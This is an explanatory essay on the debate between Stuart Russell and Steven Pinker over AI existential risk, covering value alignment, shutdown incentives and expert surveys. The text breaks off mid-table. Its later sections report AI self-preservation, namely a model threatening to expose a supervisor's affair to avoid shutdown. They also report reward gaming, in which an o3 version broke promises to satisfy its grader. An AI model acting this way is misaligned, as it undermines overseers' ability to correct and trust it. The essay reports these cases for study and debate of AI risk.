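# Stuart Russell and Steven Pinker on whether AI threatens human survival

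## How did Russell and Pinker come to disagree about AI?

Stuart Russell and Steven Pinker have argued since 2014, in essays, books and a joint podcast, about whether artificial intelligence could end humanity. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes that a sufficiently capable machine pursuing a fixed goal could escape human control. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, believes that people who fear this misunderstand what intelligence is and ignore how engineers work.

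Russell wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. The first edition, from 1995, ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which may be why Air Mail's *The View from Here* dates Russell's warnings to the 1990s. Russell describes a slower change of mind in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the 1995 section reached no firm conclusions, and that by 2013 he had come to think superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried the idea out on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. On 19 April 2014 he published an article in the Huffington Post with the physicists Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. He writes that he was then "publicly committed" to the view that his field posed a potential risk to his species.

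Pinker studies language, vision and social relations, and has written popular books about the mind and, more recently, human progress. He accepts that a machine could in principle think, because he holds the computational theory of mind, on which thinking is a physical process of handling information that things other than brains can carry out. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) granted that a machine could match and exceed the human mind, but doubted that anyone would ever have the sustained economic motive to build one.

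A few terms recur throughout the dispute. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects; the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2002. *Superintelligence* means a machine that makes better decisions than people across nearly all real-world tasks. A machine's *objective* is what its makers build it to achieve, which amounts to a ranking of possible futures. AI researchers often write the objective as a function U that gives each outcome s a number. If an action a leads to outcome s with probability P(s | a), the machine chooses the action for which this sum is highest:

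Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

In a 2015 essay for Edge, a website that publishes short pieces by scientists, Russell complained that AI researchers work hard on estimating probabilities and finding the best action but take the utility function U as given. If the decisions turn out badly, he said, they blame the function rather than the AI system. Russell calls this approach, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it, the *standard model*. He finds the same approach in other fields, where control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise utility. The *value alignment problem* is the problem of making a machine's objective match what people want. The usual illustration is King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for.

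### The exchange from 2014 to 2020

In November 2014, Russell and Pinker both contributed to an Edge discussion of "the myth of AI". Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a line he has reused several times since. Russell called his piece "Of Myths and Moonshine", after the word the physicist Ernest Rutherford used on 11 September 1933 to dismiss the prospect of power from atoms. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that nobody has to prove that AI will end in disaster, because a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough. He thought that Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had supplied such an argument and that most of the other contributors were ignoring it.

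Edge's annual question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Russell answered that a machine that is very good at pursuing its objective will still make bad decisions if the objective is wrong. Pinker answered that fears of computers running amok are "a waste of emotional energy". He expected slow progress that would give engineers plenty of time to add safeguards along the way.

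Pinker discussed the subject at greater length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in which he argued that human life has improved and can keep improving. In the chapter on existential threats, he treated climate change and nuclear war as serious problems that people can solve. He considered AI a technology like any other, which engineers develop incrementally and test before use.

Russell and Pinker both contributed essays to a book published in February 2019. *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019) collects 25 essays that take as their starting point *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of how animals, machines and societies use feedback to steer themselves. Russell and Pinker drew nearly opposite lessons from Wiener.

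Russell's chapter, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", takes its title from a paper that Wiener published in 1960. Wiener had just seen Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel did. He wrote that anyone who relies on a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with needs to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. He was describing what became known decades later as the value alignment problem. Russell argues that superintelligent machines may have imperfectly specified objectives that conflict with ours, and that people may be unable to overcome the machines' motive to preserve themselves in order to achieve those objectives.

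Pinker acknowledged the warning, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* he quoted an early version of it, in which Wiener compares a learning machine to a djinni under no obligation to decide as we would. But he thought it was hard to reconcile with Wiener's better idea, that laws, norms and institutions are channels of feedback through which a society corrects its course. In Pinker's view, a society can control its technology if those channels work, and prophets of doom overlook them.

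Pinker's main evidence came from the history of surveillance and free speech. He argued that if technology drove repression, Western countries would have become steadily more repressive. But they burned heretics when people still wrote with quills, and television comedians now ridicule the American president every night. Today the most technologically advanced countries also score highest on indexes of democracy. Pinker concluded that almost all the variation in freedom of thought comes from norms and institutions. The comparison works well for surveillance, because a government has to choose to use it. It applies to AI only if people can still choose, and they could not in the case Wiener described in 1960, of a machine we cannot effectively interfere with. Pinker wrote that Wiener's faith in ideas counteracted his fear of machines, but Wiener gave the warning Russell quotes six years after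 the last edition of the book Pinker was reading.

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. In it he argued that the standard model is a dead end and proposed replacing it with machines that pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Because of that uncertainty, the machines would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

Russell and Pinker then discussed the question directly on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, released on 15 June 2020. It runs to almost two hours, and roughly the last forty minutes deal with existential risk. Before that, they agreed about a good deal. Pinker said that a system's intelligence does not by definition give it any particular goals, and that Russell would probably say the same. Both were also irritated by enthusiasm for deep learning, the training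 of large neural networks on examples. Pinker had spent much of the late 1980s and 1990s arguing against its forerunners. Russell, though more pessimistic than Pinker about the dangers of AI, predicted that researchers would "hit a wall" unless they brought back older ideas from the field.

### Russell on a list of sceptics

In the oddest episode of the dispute, Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* named Stuart Russell among the "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that high-level AI poses the threat of "an existential catastrophe". In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science adaptation of the book's pages on AI, Pinker wrote that some smart people take the danger seriously, but that those who are not losing sleep include "most experts in artificial intelligence and most experts in human intelligence". He backed this claim in the book with the list that included Russell.

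In the main text, Pinker also quoted Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", since engineers just call it building bridges. Likewise, Pinker wrote, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI. Russell had made a similar comparison in "Of Myths and Moonshine", where he wrote that value alignment should be an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of nuclear fusion research. But Russell was asking AI researchers to change the goals of their field so that it would come to resemble bridge-building, while Pinker used the bridges to describe how the field already works.

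By the time the book came out, Russell had been on record for almost four years and had already been through a similar dispute. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled colleagues on when superintelligence would arrive. Russell chose "more than 25 years", as did 67.5 percent of respondents. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and reported in MIT Technology Review that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Russell's response had been "completely misconstrued". A person can expect superintelligence to be decades away and still think it dangerous, just as a person can worry about the climate at the end of the century. The same year, the research group AI Impacts polled AI researchers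 on the subject and quoted an argument by Russell to present them with the case for danger.

The objection to Pinker's list reached a wide audience on 26 January 2019, when Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who works on threats to human survival, attacked the whole chapter in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019). Torres thought listing Russell as a sceptic was "a bit like calling Darwin a creationist". Torres had emailed Russell about it, and Russell agreed that it was "an incorrect characterization".

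Pinker replied within days, in an email that its recipient published with his permission. He conceded that Russell worries about "poorly designed" AI systems. But he pointed out that Russell's article also states that "there are reasons for optimism" and lists five ways people will manage the risks. These seemed to Pinker to be reasons why the apocalyptic fears were ill-conceived in the first place. He accused Russell of a "two-step" common among those who spread fear of AI, in which they imagine an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards. Pinker wrote that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard, and that no one would build a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips.

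The article he meant is almost certainly Russell's 2015 answer on Edge, which discusses the paper-clip machine and then gives exactly five reasons for optimism:

- People have left a vast record of what they do and of what they think about it, from which machines can learn.
- Machines can share with one another what they learn about human values.
- Companies have strong economic incentives to solve the problem, since household robots and self-driving cars will need it solved.
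- Learning what people value does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
- A cautious machine that starts out very unsure about human values could question us at length before doing anything serious.

These are reasons to expect that research on value alignment can succeed, but Russell did not offer them as reasons to think it unnecessary. Earlier in the essay, he warned of "perhaps even species-ending problems" if machines with misaligned values become more capable than people, and he used Rutherford's example to tease those who see no conceivable risk for centuries. Just before the list, he wrote that he did not think the problem would be easy in practice.

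So the listing was wrong. Pinker's claim was about Russell's public statements, and Russell had publicly said the reverse at least four times by 2018, once under a headline beginning "Yes, We Are Worried". A single sentence about optimism does not outweigh those statements. When Torres pointed out a smaller mistake, in the name of a research centre, Pinker thanked Torres and corrected it in the next printing, but he defended the entry on Russell.

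In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) suspected Pinker of something worse than carelessness. Olle Häggström, who had written a book on the dangers of emerging technology, sat on a panel with Pinker in Brussels in October 2017. By his account, he explained how a machine's final goals differ from the goals it adopts as means to them, and minutes later heard Pinker make the mistake he had just tried to prevent. Häggström is not a neutral witness, because he has written a paper with Torres, and his story does not show that Pinker misclassified Russell on purpose.

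I think a more charitable reading fits the email better. Russell fears that things will go badly if the field carries on with the standard model. Pinker finds it so obvious that engineers won't do this that he takes the "if" as a retraction. He considers safeguards part of what engineering means, whereas Russell thinks they won't exist until somebody redesigns the field.

### Do most AI researchers dismiss the threat?

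Pinker's larger claim could be true even without Russell on the list. He put it more strongly in the email than in the book, writing that climate change is real and accepted by 97 percent of climate scientists, while the existential threat from AI is hypothetical and "dismissed by most AI researchers". As evidence, he pointed to the list and to a survey he had cited.

That survey was probably Bostrom's, since the words "existential catastrophe" on Pinker's list match one of the answers Bostrom offered. Bostrom had polled the hundred most cited AI researchers about the likely effect of human-level machine intelligence on humanity. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that it would be either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This figure combines mild harm with extinction, and a respondent could meet the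 threshold while thinking a good outcome much more likely. Pinker could fairly have said that the poll does not show a majority expecting catastrophe, though it does not show a majority dismissing one either. Etzioni's poll does not support Pinker's case, because Etzioni asked only about dates.

In January 2024, AI Impacts released a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, which is close to the definition of existential risk given above. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents put it at 5 percent or more. The typical respondent therefore thinks such a disaster unlikely, as Pinker does, but 5 percent is higher than people usually give a danger they dismiss.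 The answers are also almost three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

Some researchers question how much the number means. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich argued that once respondents accept this assumption, almost any answer can be used to support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because nobody had specified how humanity was supposed to die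 out.

The survey's sample may also have been unrepresentative. About one in seven of those invited replied, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it is worth knowing whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

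Dietterich's complaint is strong, but it does little to help Pinker's case. Bostrom's respondents also had to assume that human-level machines would arrive. If such polls are poor evidence that AI is dangerous, they are equally poor evidence that experts have examined the danger and found none.

Pinker's claim holds only in a weaker form, that many experts were unworried, and Russell never denied that. IEEE Spectrum ran an article based on a chapter of Russell's *Human Compatible* under the title *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Since then, some eminent researchers have publicly taken Russell's side. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and that month signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. However, people who sign statements are self-selected, even more than people who answer surveys. Dietterich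 doubts that most respondents to such polls analyze the risk carefully, and he would rather see the money spent on polls go to researchers who do.

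## Could a machine do great harm while pursuing the goals we gave it?

Pinker and Russell both start from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Hume meant that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but cannot tell them what to want. Bostrom applied the idea to machines as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it drives better. Pinker accepts the thesis, which he called a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume's distinction on the Future of Life Institute podcast, but he finds it reassuring while Russell finds it alarming.

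### Would a machine want power?

Pinker thinks people who expect a superintelligent machine to treat us as we treated the dodo are confusing intelligence with motivation. Humans like to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is a competition, and in our species those desires evolved together with intelligence. Engineers have no reason to build them into a machine. This is his "alpha-male psychology" argument. In 2015 he added that people who predict doom never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

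Russell agrees that nobody will build a will to power into a machine, and said on the podcast that he knew of no serious thinker who worries about one. He argues that a machine that can plan will work out that it cannot finish its task if someone turns it off, and that more money or computing power would help with nearly any task. Staying on and gaining resources are therefore *instrumental subgoals*, which a machine pursues only because they help with something else. As he says, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." A machine needs no ambition or fear of death to resist being turned off, so the alpha-male argument does not address his worry.

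Pinker called this reply fallacious. He offered two counterexamples on the Future of Life Institute podcast: his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee that stings an intruder dies for its colony.

The iPhone is a poor test because it doesn't plan. It never compares a future in which it works with one in which it has been dropped in a toilet, so it has no subgoals. The bee does show that a creature can be built to serve something other than its own survival, and that it will die when dying serves that goal. But bees also feed themselves and flee danger when their deaths wouldn't help the colony. By Russell's argument, a machine would likewise accept being shut down if that helped with its objective, and would otherwise have a reason to avoid it. Pinker has refuted the claim that every intelligent system must by definition preserve itself, but Russell needs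 only the weaker claim that most objectives give a planning machine some reason to do so.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a better objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that a machine may have many final goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. Survival can therefore help with one goal without helping with the whole set. Thorstad compares such a machine to his dog, who would like to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down should also raise the machine's estimate of the chance that carrying on would be disastrous, which gives it a reason to comply if it cares about disasters.

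Thorstad's objection works only if the machine's objective accounts for what people want. The danger of instrumental subgoals therefore depends on whether people can give a machine the right objective, which is the value alignment problem.

### One goal or many?

The best-known illustrations of the problem are stories about a machine that takes an order too literally. A machine told to make paper clips turns all available matter, including us, into paper clips. One told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, in a story from Russell's own book, is told to cure cancer and gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it a single goal. Even a car, he said on the podcast, has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler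 and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. The machine, in his view, would also have to be clever enough to rewire brains yet too stupid to understand a simple request. Pinker holds that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", as is working out what a speaker means.

Russell replied that the number of goals is "a complete red herring". Uber's software already weighs several goals when it plans a ride to the airport. A machine with several goals needs some way to trade them off, which lets it rank any possible future against any other, and that ranking is its objective. The danger is that the ranking will differ from ours because its makers left something out. If an objective has a thousand terms, Russell said, there are probably a million more that nobody thought of. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing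 to change it, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "intelligent". Russell uses it to mean skill at achieving an objective, whatever it is. Pinker also includes good judgment about which objectives matter, so he can call a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell eventually suggested dropping the word and talking about a "superoptimizer" instead.

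Pinker's usage fits badly with his alpha-male argument, in which he says that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If so, making a machine more intelligent will not supply a goal that its makers forgot. Skill at balancing speed against safety does not help if safety is not one of the machine's goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued, much as Pinker does, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell accepts that it might understand them perfectly well, but says they would be "none of its concern".

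Pinker could answer that a machine whose objective is to do what people mean will get better at doing so as it becomes more intelligent. That seems right, and such a machine is close to what Russell wants, but somebody first has to give it that objective.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

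A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people have 90 units of some resource to divide among three things they value, a, b and c, and that the true value of a division is a × b × c. The best they can do is to put 30 units into each, which is worth 27,000. Now suppose that they hand the job to a machine and forget to mention c, so that its objective is a × b. If the machine starts from a division that favours c, this is what happens as it improves its score:

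| a | b | c | Machine's score (a × b) | True value (a × b × c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 7,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 0 |

At first the machine does people a great deal of good, but its score keeps rising after the true value has peaked. By the end, it has the best possible score and has produced nothing of value. It takes units from c only because that is where the spare ones are.

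The example depends on several assumptions. All three things draw on one budget, so the machine can take from c to increase a and b. Nothing limits how much it takes. If c had to stay at 20 or above, the machine would stop at 35, 35 and 20, which is worth 24,500. The machine also reaches the optimum, whereas a weaker one might get stuck near the middle of the table. Finally, the three values are multiplied, so losing any one of them reduces the total to zero. If the true value were a + b + c, the last row would be worth 90, like every other row.

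Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, doubted that Russell's general claim was obvious. A machine that must make as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world, but a machine that must make 15 widgets might just make them. Armstrong then found a problem with his own counterexample. Suppose the machine's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Because accidents make v vary, the expected score is

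−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Once ordinary good work brings the average to 15, the second term cannot be improved further, and the machine can only improve its score by reducing the variance. It might do so by building spare factories, seizing its suppliers and removing people who could interfere. So a modest target helps less than it seems to. A forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, raises the weaker objection that a machine that knows little about the universe might avoid drastic steps it could not reverse. But the post concedes that this probably would not improve our chances of survival.

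Two of Russell's colleagues at Berkeley worked out when the claim holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world with L attributes that people value and a machine whose objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete. The authors prove that optimising any such incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any level one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

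- For every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world too far in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough to do the damage.

The theorem holds whatever algorithm the machine uses. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete objectives allow a machine to improve its score forever while utility keeps returning to a decent level. The condition tends to hold when people get less from each extra unit of something, or when each extra unit takes more resources. The paper illustrates the result with a model of a website whose utility depends on advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. For every pair of these used as the machine's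 objective, overall utility ended up lower than when the machine started.

Pinker expects engineers to adjust AI constantly as they learn how it behaves, and the paper also gives this view some support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they update the objective at regular intervals. But the machine must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not stop them from making the next update. Russell doubts that a machine with a fixed objective would meet the last condition.

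Experimenters have seen the same rise and fall in AI training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised an AI system harder and harder against an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. The stand-in's score kept rising, while true performance peaked and then declined. The study measured "true" performance with another, fixed scoring model, so it shows the pattern in a laboratory but not how large the effect is with human judges.

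### The click-through case

Russell's favourite real example is an exchange he had on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who directed the company's AI research. As Russell told it on the Future of Life Institute podcast, LeCun wrote that there was no real risk, because only a fool would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimising click-through, the rate at which people click on what a system shows them. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when Russell asked why, replied that it was the incorrect objective.

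We have only Russell's account of the exchange with LeCun, but it is a good reply to the claim that no competent engineer would make such a mistake. Facebook's engineers were competent, and clicks must have seemed a reasonable measure of what people wanted to see. The story also supports Pinker in one respect, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. It could do so because a ranking algorithm cannot resist being changed. Russell stressed that these algorithms are very simple and "don't know that human beings exist at all". Elsewhere, he blames them for "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", a much bigger claim that the exchange with LeCun does nothing to establish.

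### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains that his uncertain machines would learn what to pursue from what people do, say and ask for, rather than from a longer list of goals. He calls the mathematical version an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot's job is to maximise the human's objective, which only the human knows.

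This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Imagine a machine that is considering a plan. It estimates a 70 percent chance that people would be pleased with the result, which would be worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that they would hate it, which would be worth −10. It has three options:

- Go ahead at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Let a person look at the plan and switch the machine off if it is bad: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

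The machine does best by leaving a person in control of the switch, because the person has information the machine lacks. If it disabled the switch, it could no longer benefit from that information.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person misjudges the plan, in either direction, a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is more than the 4 expected from going ahead as long as e is below 0.3. But a machine that is 99 percent sure of its plan expects 9.8 from going ahead and 9.9 − 10e from waiting, so it will wait only for a person who errs less than 1 percent of the time. A machine that is completely certain of its objective and its plan gains nothing by waiting. This is why Russell objects to fixed objectives, however carefully someone writes them.

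People's goals are also hard to infer from their behavior, because people don't always act rationally. As Russell notes, a machine that assumed they did would watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Russell admits that human preferences pose a deeper difficulty because they change, and a machine can change them. In the example, the machine could raise its expected score from 7 to 10 by persuading people to like the plan. Russell said on the podcast that nobody can prevent this completely, because anything a machine does will have some effect on what people want. He does not know how to separate reasonable from unreasonable influence. It is also unclear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has now or those they will have in ten years.

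### What recent AI systems do

Today's AI models support Pinker on one important point. They interpret instructions in context, which makes the literal-minded machine in the dam story look dated. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a reservoir does not have to tell it not to flood the town downstream. Thorstad makes a similar point against a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that machines will tend to avoid shutdown in situations they did not meet in training. The theorem assumes that a machine is equally likely to learn any objective that fits its training, however strange the behaviour that objective would produce elsewhere. Real models generalise better than that. Thorstad writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake.

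But some models have acted to keep themselves running. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's iPhone example, and the model did it without anyone deliberately giving it an alpha male's psychology. Thorstad accepts that such results show resistance to shutdown in some situations. But he denies that we can learn much from them about what a model would do if continuing to run meant a catastrophe for humanity, which no experiment of this kind has tested.

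The most direct evidence on wrong objectives comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader rewards. Usually nobody can tell which, because both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

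The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and other copies learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

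The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for the early version were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

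Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late version was just better at absorbing documents. They used trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against one another. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, with no grader involved, which makes better absorption of documents a less likely explanation.

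On Russell's view, this is the failure he described in the standard model. Training optimised a score, the score left something out, and more training made the model pursue the score more strongly. The model could still identify what its developers wanted. In one published example, it recalled that leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and broke its promise. This is evidence against Pinker's idea that the ability to interpret people's intentions is itself a safeguard.

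Pinker could fairly reply that the researchers tested a model that had not yet been through safety training. They found the fault themselves, in short programming exercises, and studied a single training run. They also acknowledge that training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But safety training might not fix the fault. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model which correctly guesses what its grader will reward will get the same marks as an honest one, so further training has nothing to correct. Their experiment did not test this, because none of the o3 versions in it had been through safety training.

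## Does superintelligence make sense, and could it be built?

Russell worries about superintelligence, but Pinker doubts the idea makes sense. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that many discussions of it would mean just as much if people said "magic" or "miracle" instead. He complained that people imagine a machine ending war in the Middle East but don't say what its intelligence would consist of or what would count as a solution.

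### A contraption of gadgets

In his *Possible Minds* essay, Pinker called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning pieces of software that each contain the knowledge needed to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children, while computers have others for recognising faces or simulating the climate. Because these problems require different knowledge, Pinker thinks it is nonsense to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", as if people and machines could be ranked on one scale.

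Pinker developed the argument in a June 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker defined intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He gave the example of a basketball strategy, which may be smart for a team trying to win but stupid for one trying to lose, and may work under NBA rules but fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will bring "just better and better gadgets".

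Russell agrees that there is no single scale of intelligence, but he doesn't think the danger depends on one. He said on the podcast that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people and can easily learn 20-digit telephone numbers, but they still don't have much of a chance against us. He had used the same example in IEEE Spectrum against Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that by this reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too.

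The example shows that one species can dominate another without beating it at everything. Pinker objected that the example assumes smarter systems will compete with us, which depends on their goals. The example also leaves open whether anyone can build a machine with the kind of broad advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees.

Pinker also complained that no logician has ever worked out what general intelligence would consist of. Russell's candidate definition, given in *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017), is *bounded optimality*. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs. If V(p) is how well program p does on average across some class of environments, the bounded optimal program is the one with the highest V(p) among those the machine can run. Like Pinker's definition, this one refers to particular environments, and it doesn't require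 omniscience. But the class of environments can be as wide as one likes. Russell noted that a program for two-player games is useless for three players, or for backgammon with its dice, until an engineer supplies a new algorithm. People learn chess and then backgammon without one, and Russell was looking for a way to make AI systems more general too.

Lacking a definition of superintelligence, Aaronson gave the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Anyone who holds the computational theory of mind, as Pinker does, should accept that such a simulation is possible in principle. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He noted that Einstein thought only a world government could save mankind, and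 said a faster Einstein would reach the same conclusion in seconds.

In July, Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, passed on a question from the writer Sarah Constantin about *g*, the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. She asked why *g*, which Pinker defends as a measure of differences between people, couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker compared it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may tend to be good fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete. He wrote that superintelligence is like Superman's "superpower", which anyone could define and would recognise on sight, though it almost certainly doesn't exist.

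Aaronson noticed that Pinker had conceded part of the argument. If we would recognise superintelligence when we saw it, the word means something, and the dispute is about whether it can exist. Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit of intelligence. The width of the birth canal and the supply of energy restricted its size, and it didn't evolve to do number theory. Pinker therefore needs some other reason to think that machines won't go far beyond us, and his best one concerns knowledge.

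### Laplace's demon and the brain in a vat

Pinker thinks that frightening stories about AI assume a machine like Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe and calculates from them everything that will ever happen. He argues that a real machine would have to learn about the world one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them, and that it could not speed up the tests. Reading the whole internet would not make it omniscient either, because "Big Data is still finite data".

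He made the same point against the sped-up Einstein, writing that "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, it takes about three days, but the experiments still take two years, so the whole project goes only about five times faster. That would still leave human competitors far behind, and the gain could be much larger in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for experiments.

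Russell's argument doesn't require an omniscient machine. He agreed on the Future of Life Institute podcast that it is "complete nonsense" to imagine a machine predicting someone's exact words a century ahead. His own example was the first Gulf War. The American generals weren't omniscient, but they made decisions faster than the Iraqi army could respond, and the allied forces defeated it step by step.

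Pinker sees another physical limit in a machine's need for people to build its processors, power them and connect it to robots. Without human cooperation, he wrote, a machine that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". His advice on a malevolent computer that is all-powerful and tamperproof was simply not to build one.

This is a good reply to stories in which a machine takes over the moment someone turns it on, but a weaker one to a machine that people find useful, since they will willingly supply the processors and connections. Dependence on human help limits a machine only while people are able and willing to withhold that help. Aaronson's sped-up geniuses never leave their simulated studies, yet he expects that people would soon have little left to do except understand and carry out their ideas.

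### From the Go board to the real world

Russell explained on the podcast how researchers might get from today's narrow successes to general superhuman ability. Machines already play Go far better than people do. He asked which restrictions make the game easier than ordinary life, and what would happen if researchers removed them one at a time while keeping the machine's decisions just as good.

| | On a Go board | In the real world |
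|---|---|---|
| What the player can see | The whole board | Only part of what matters |
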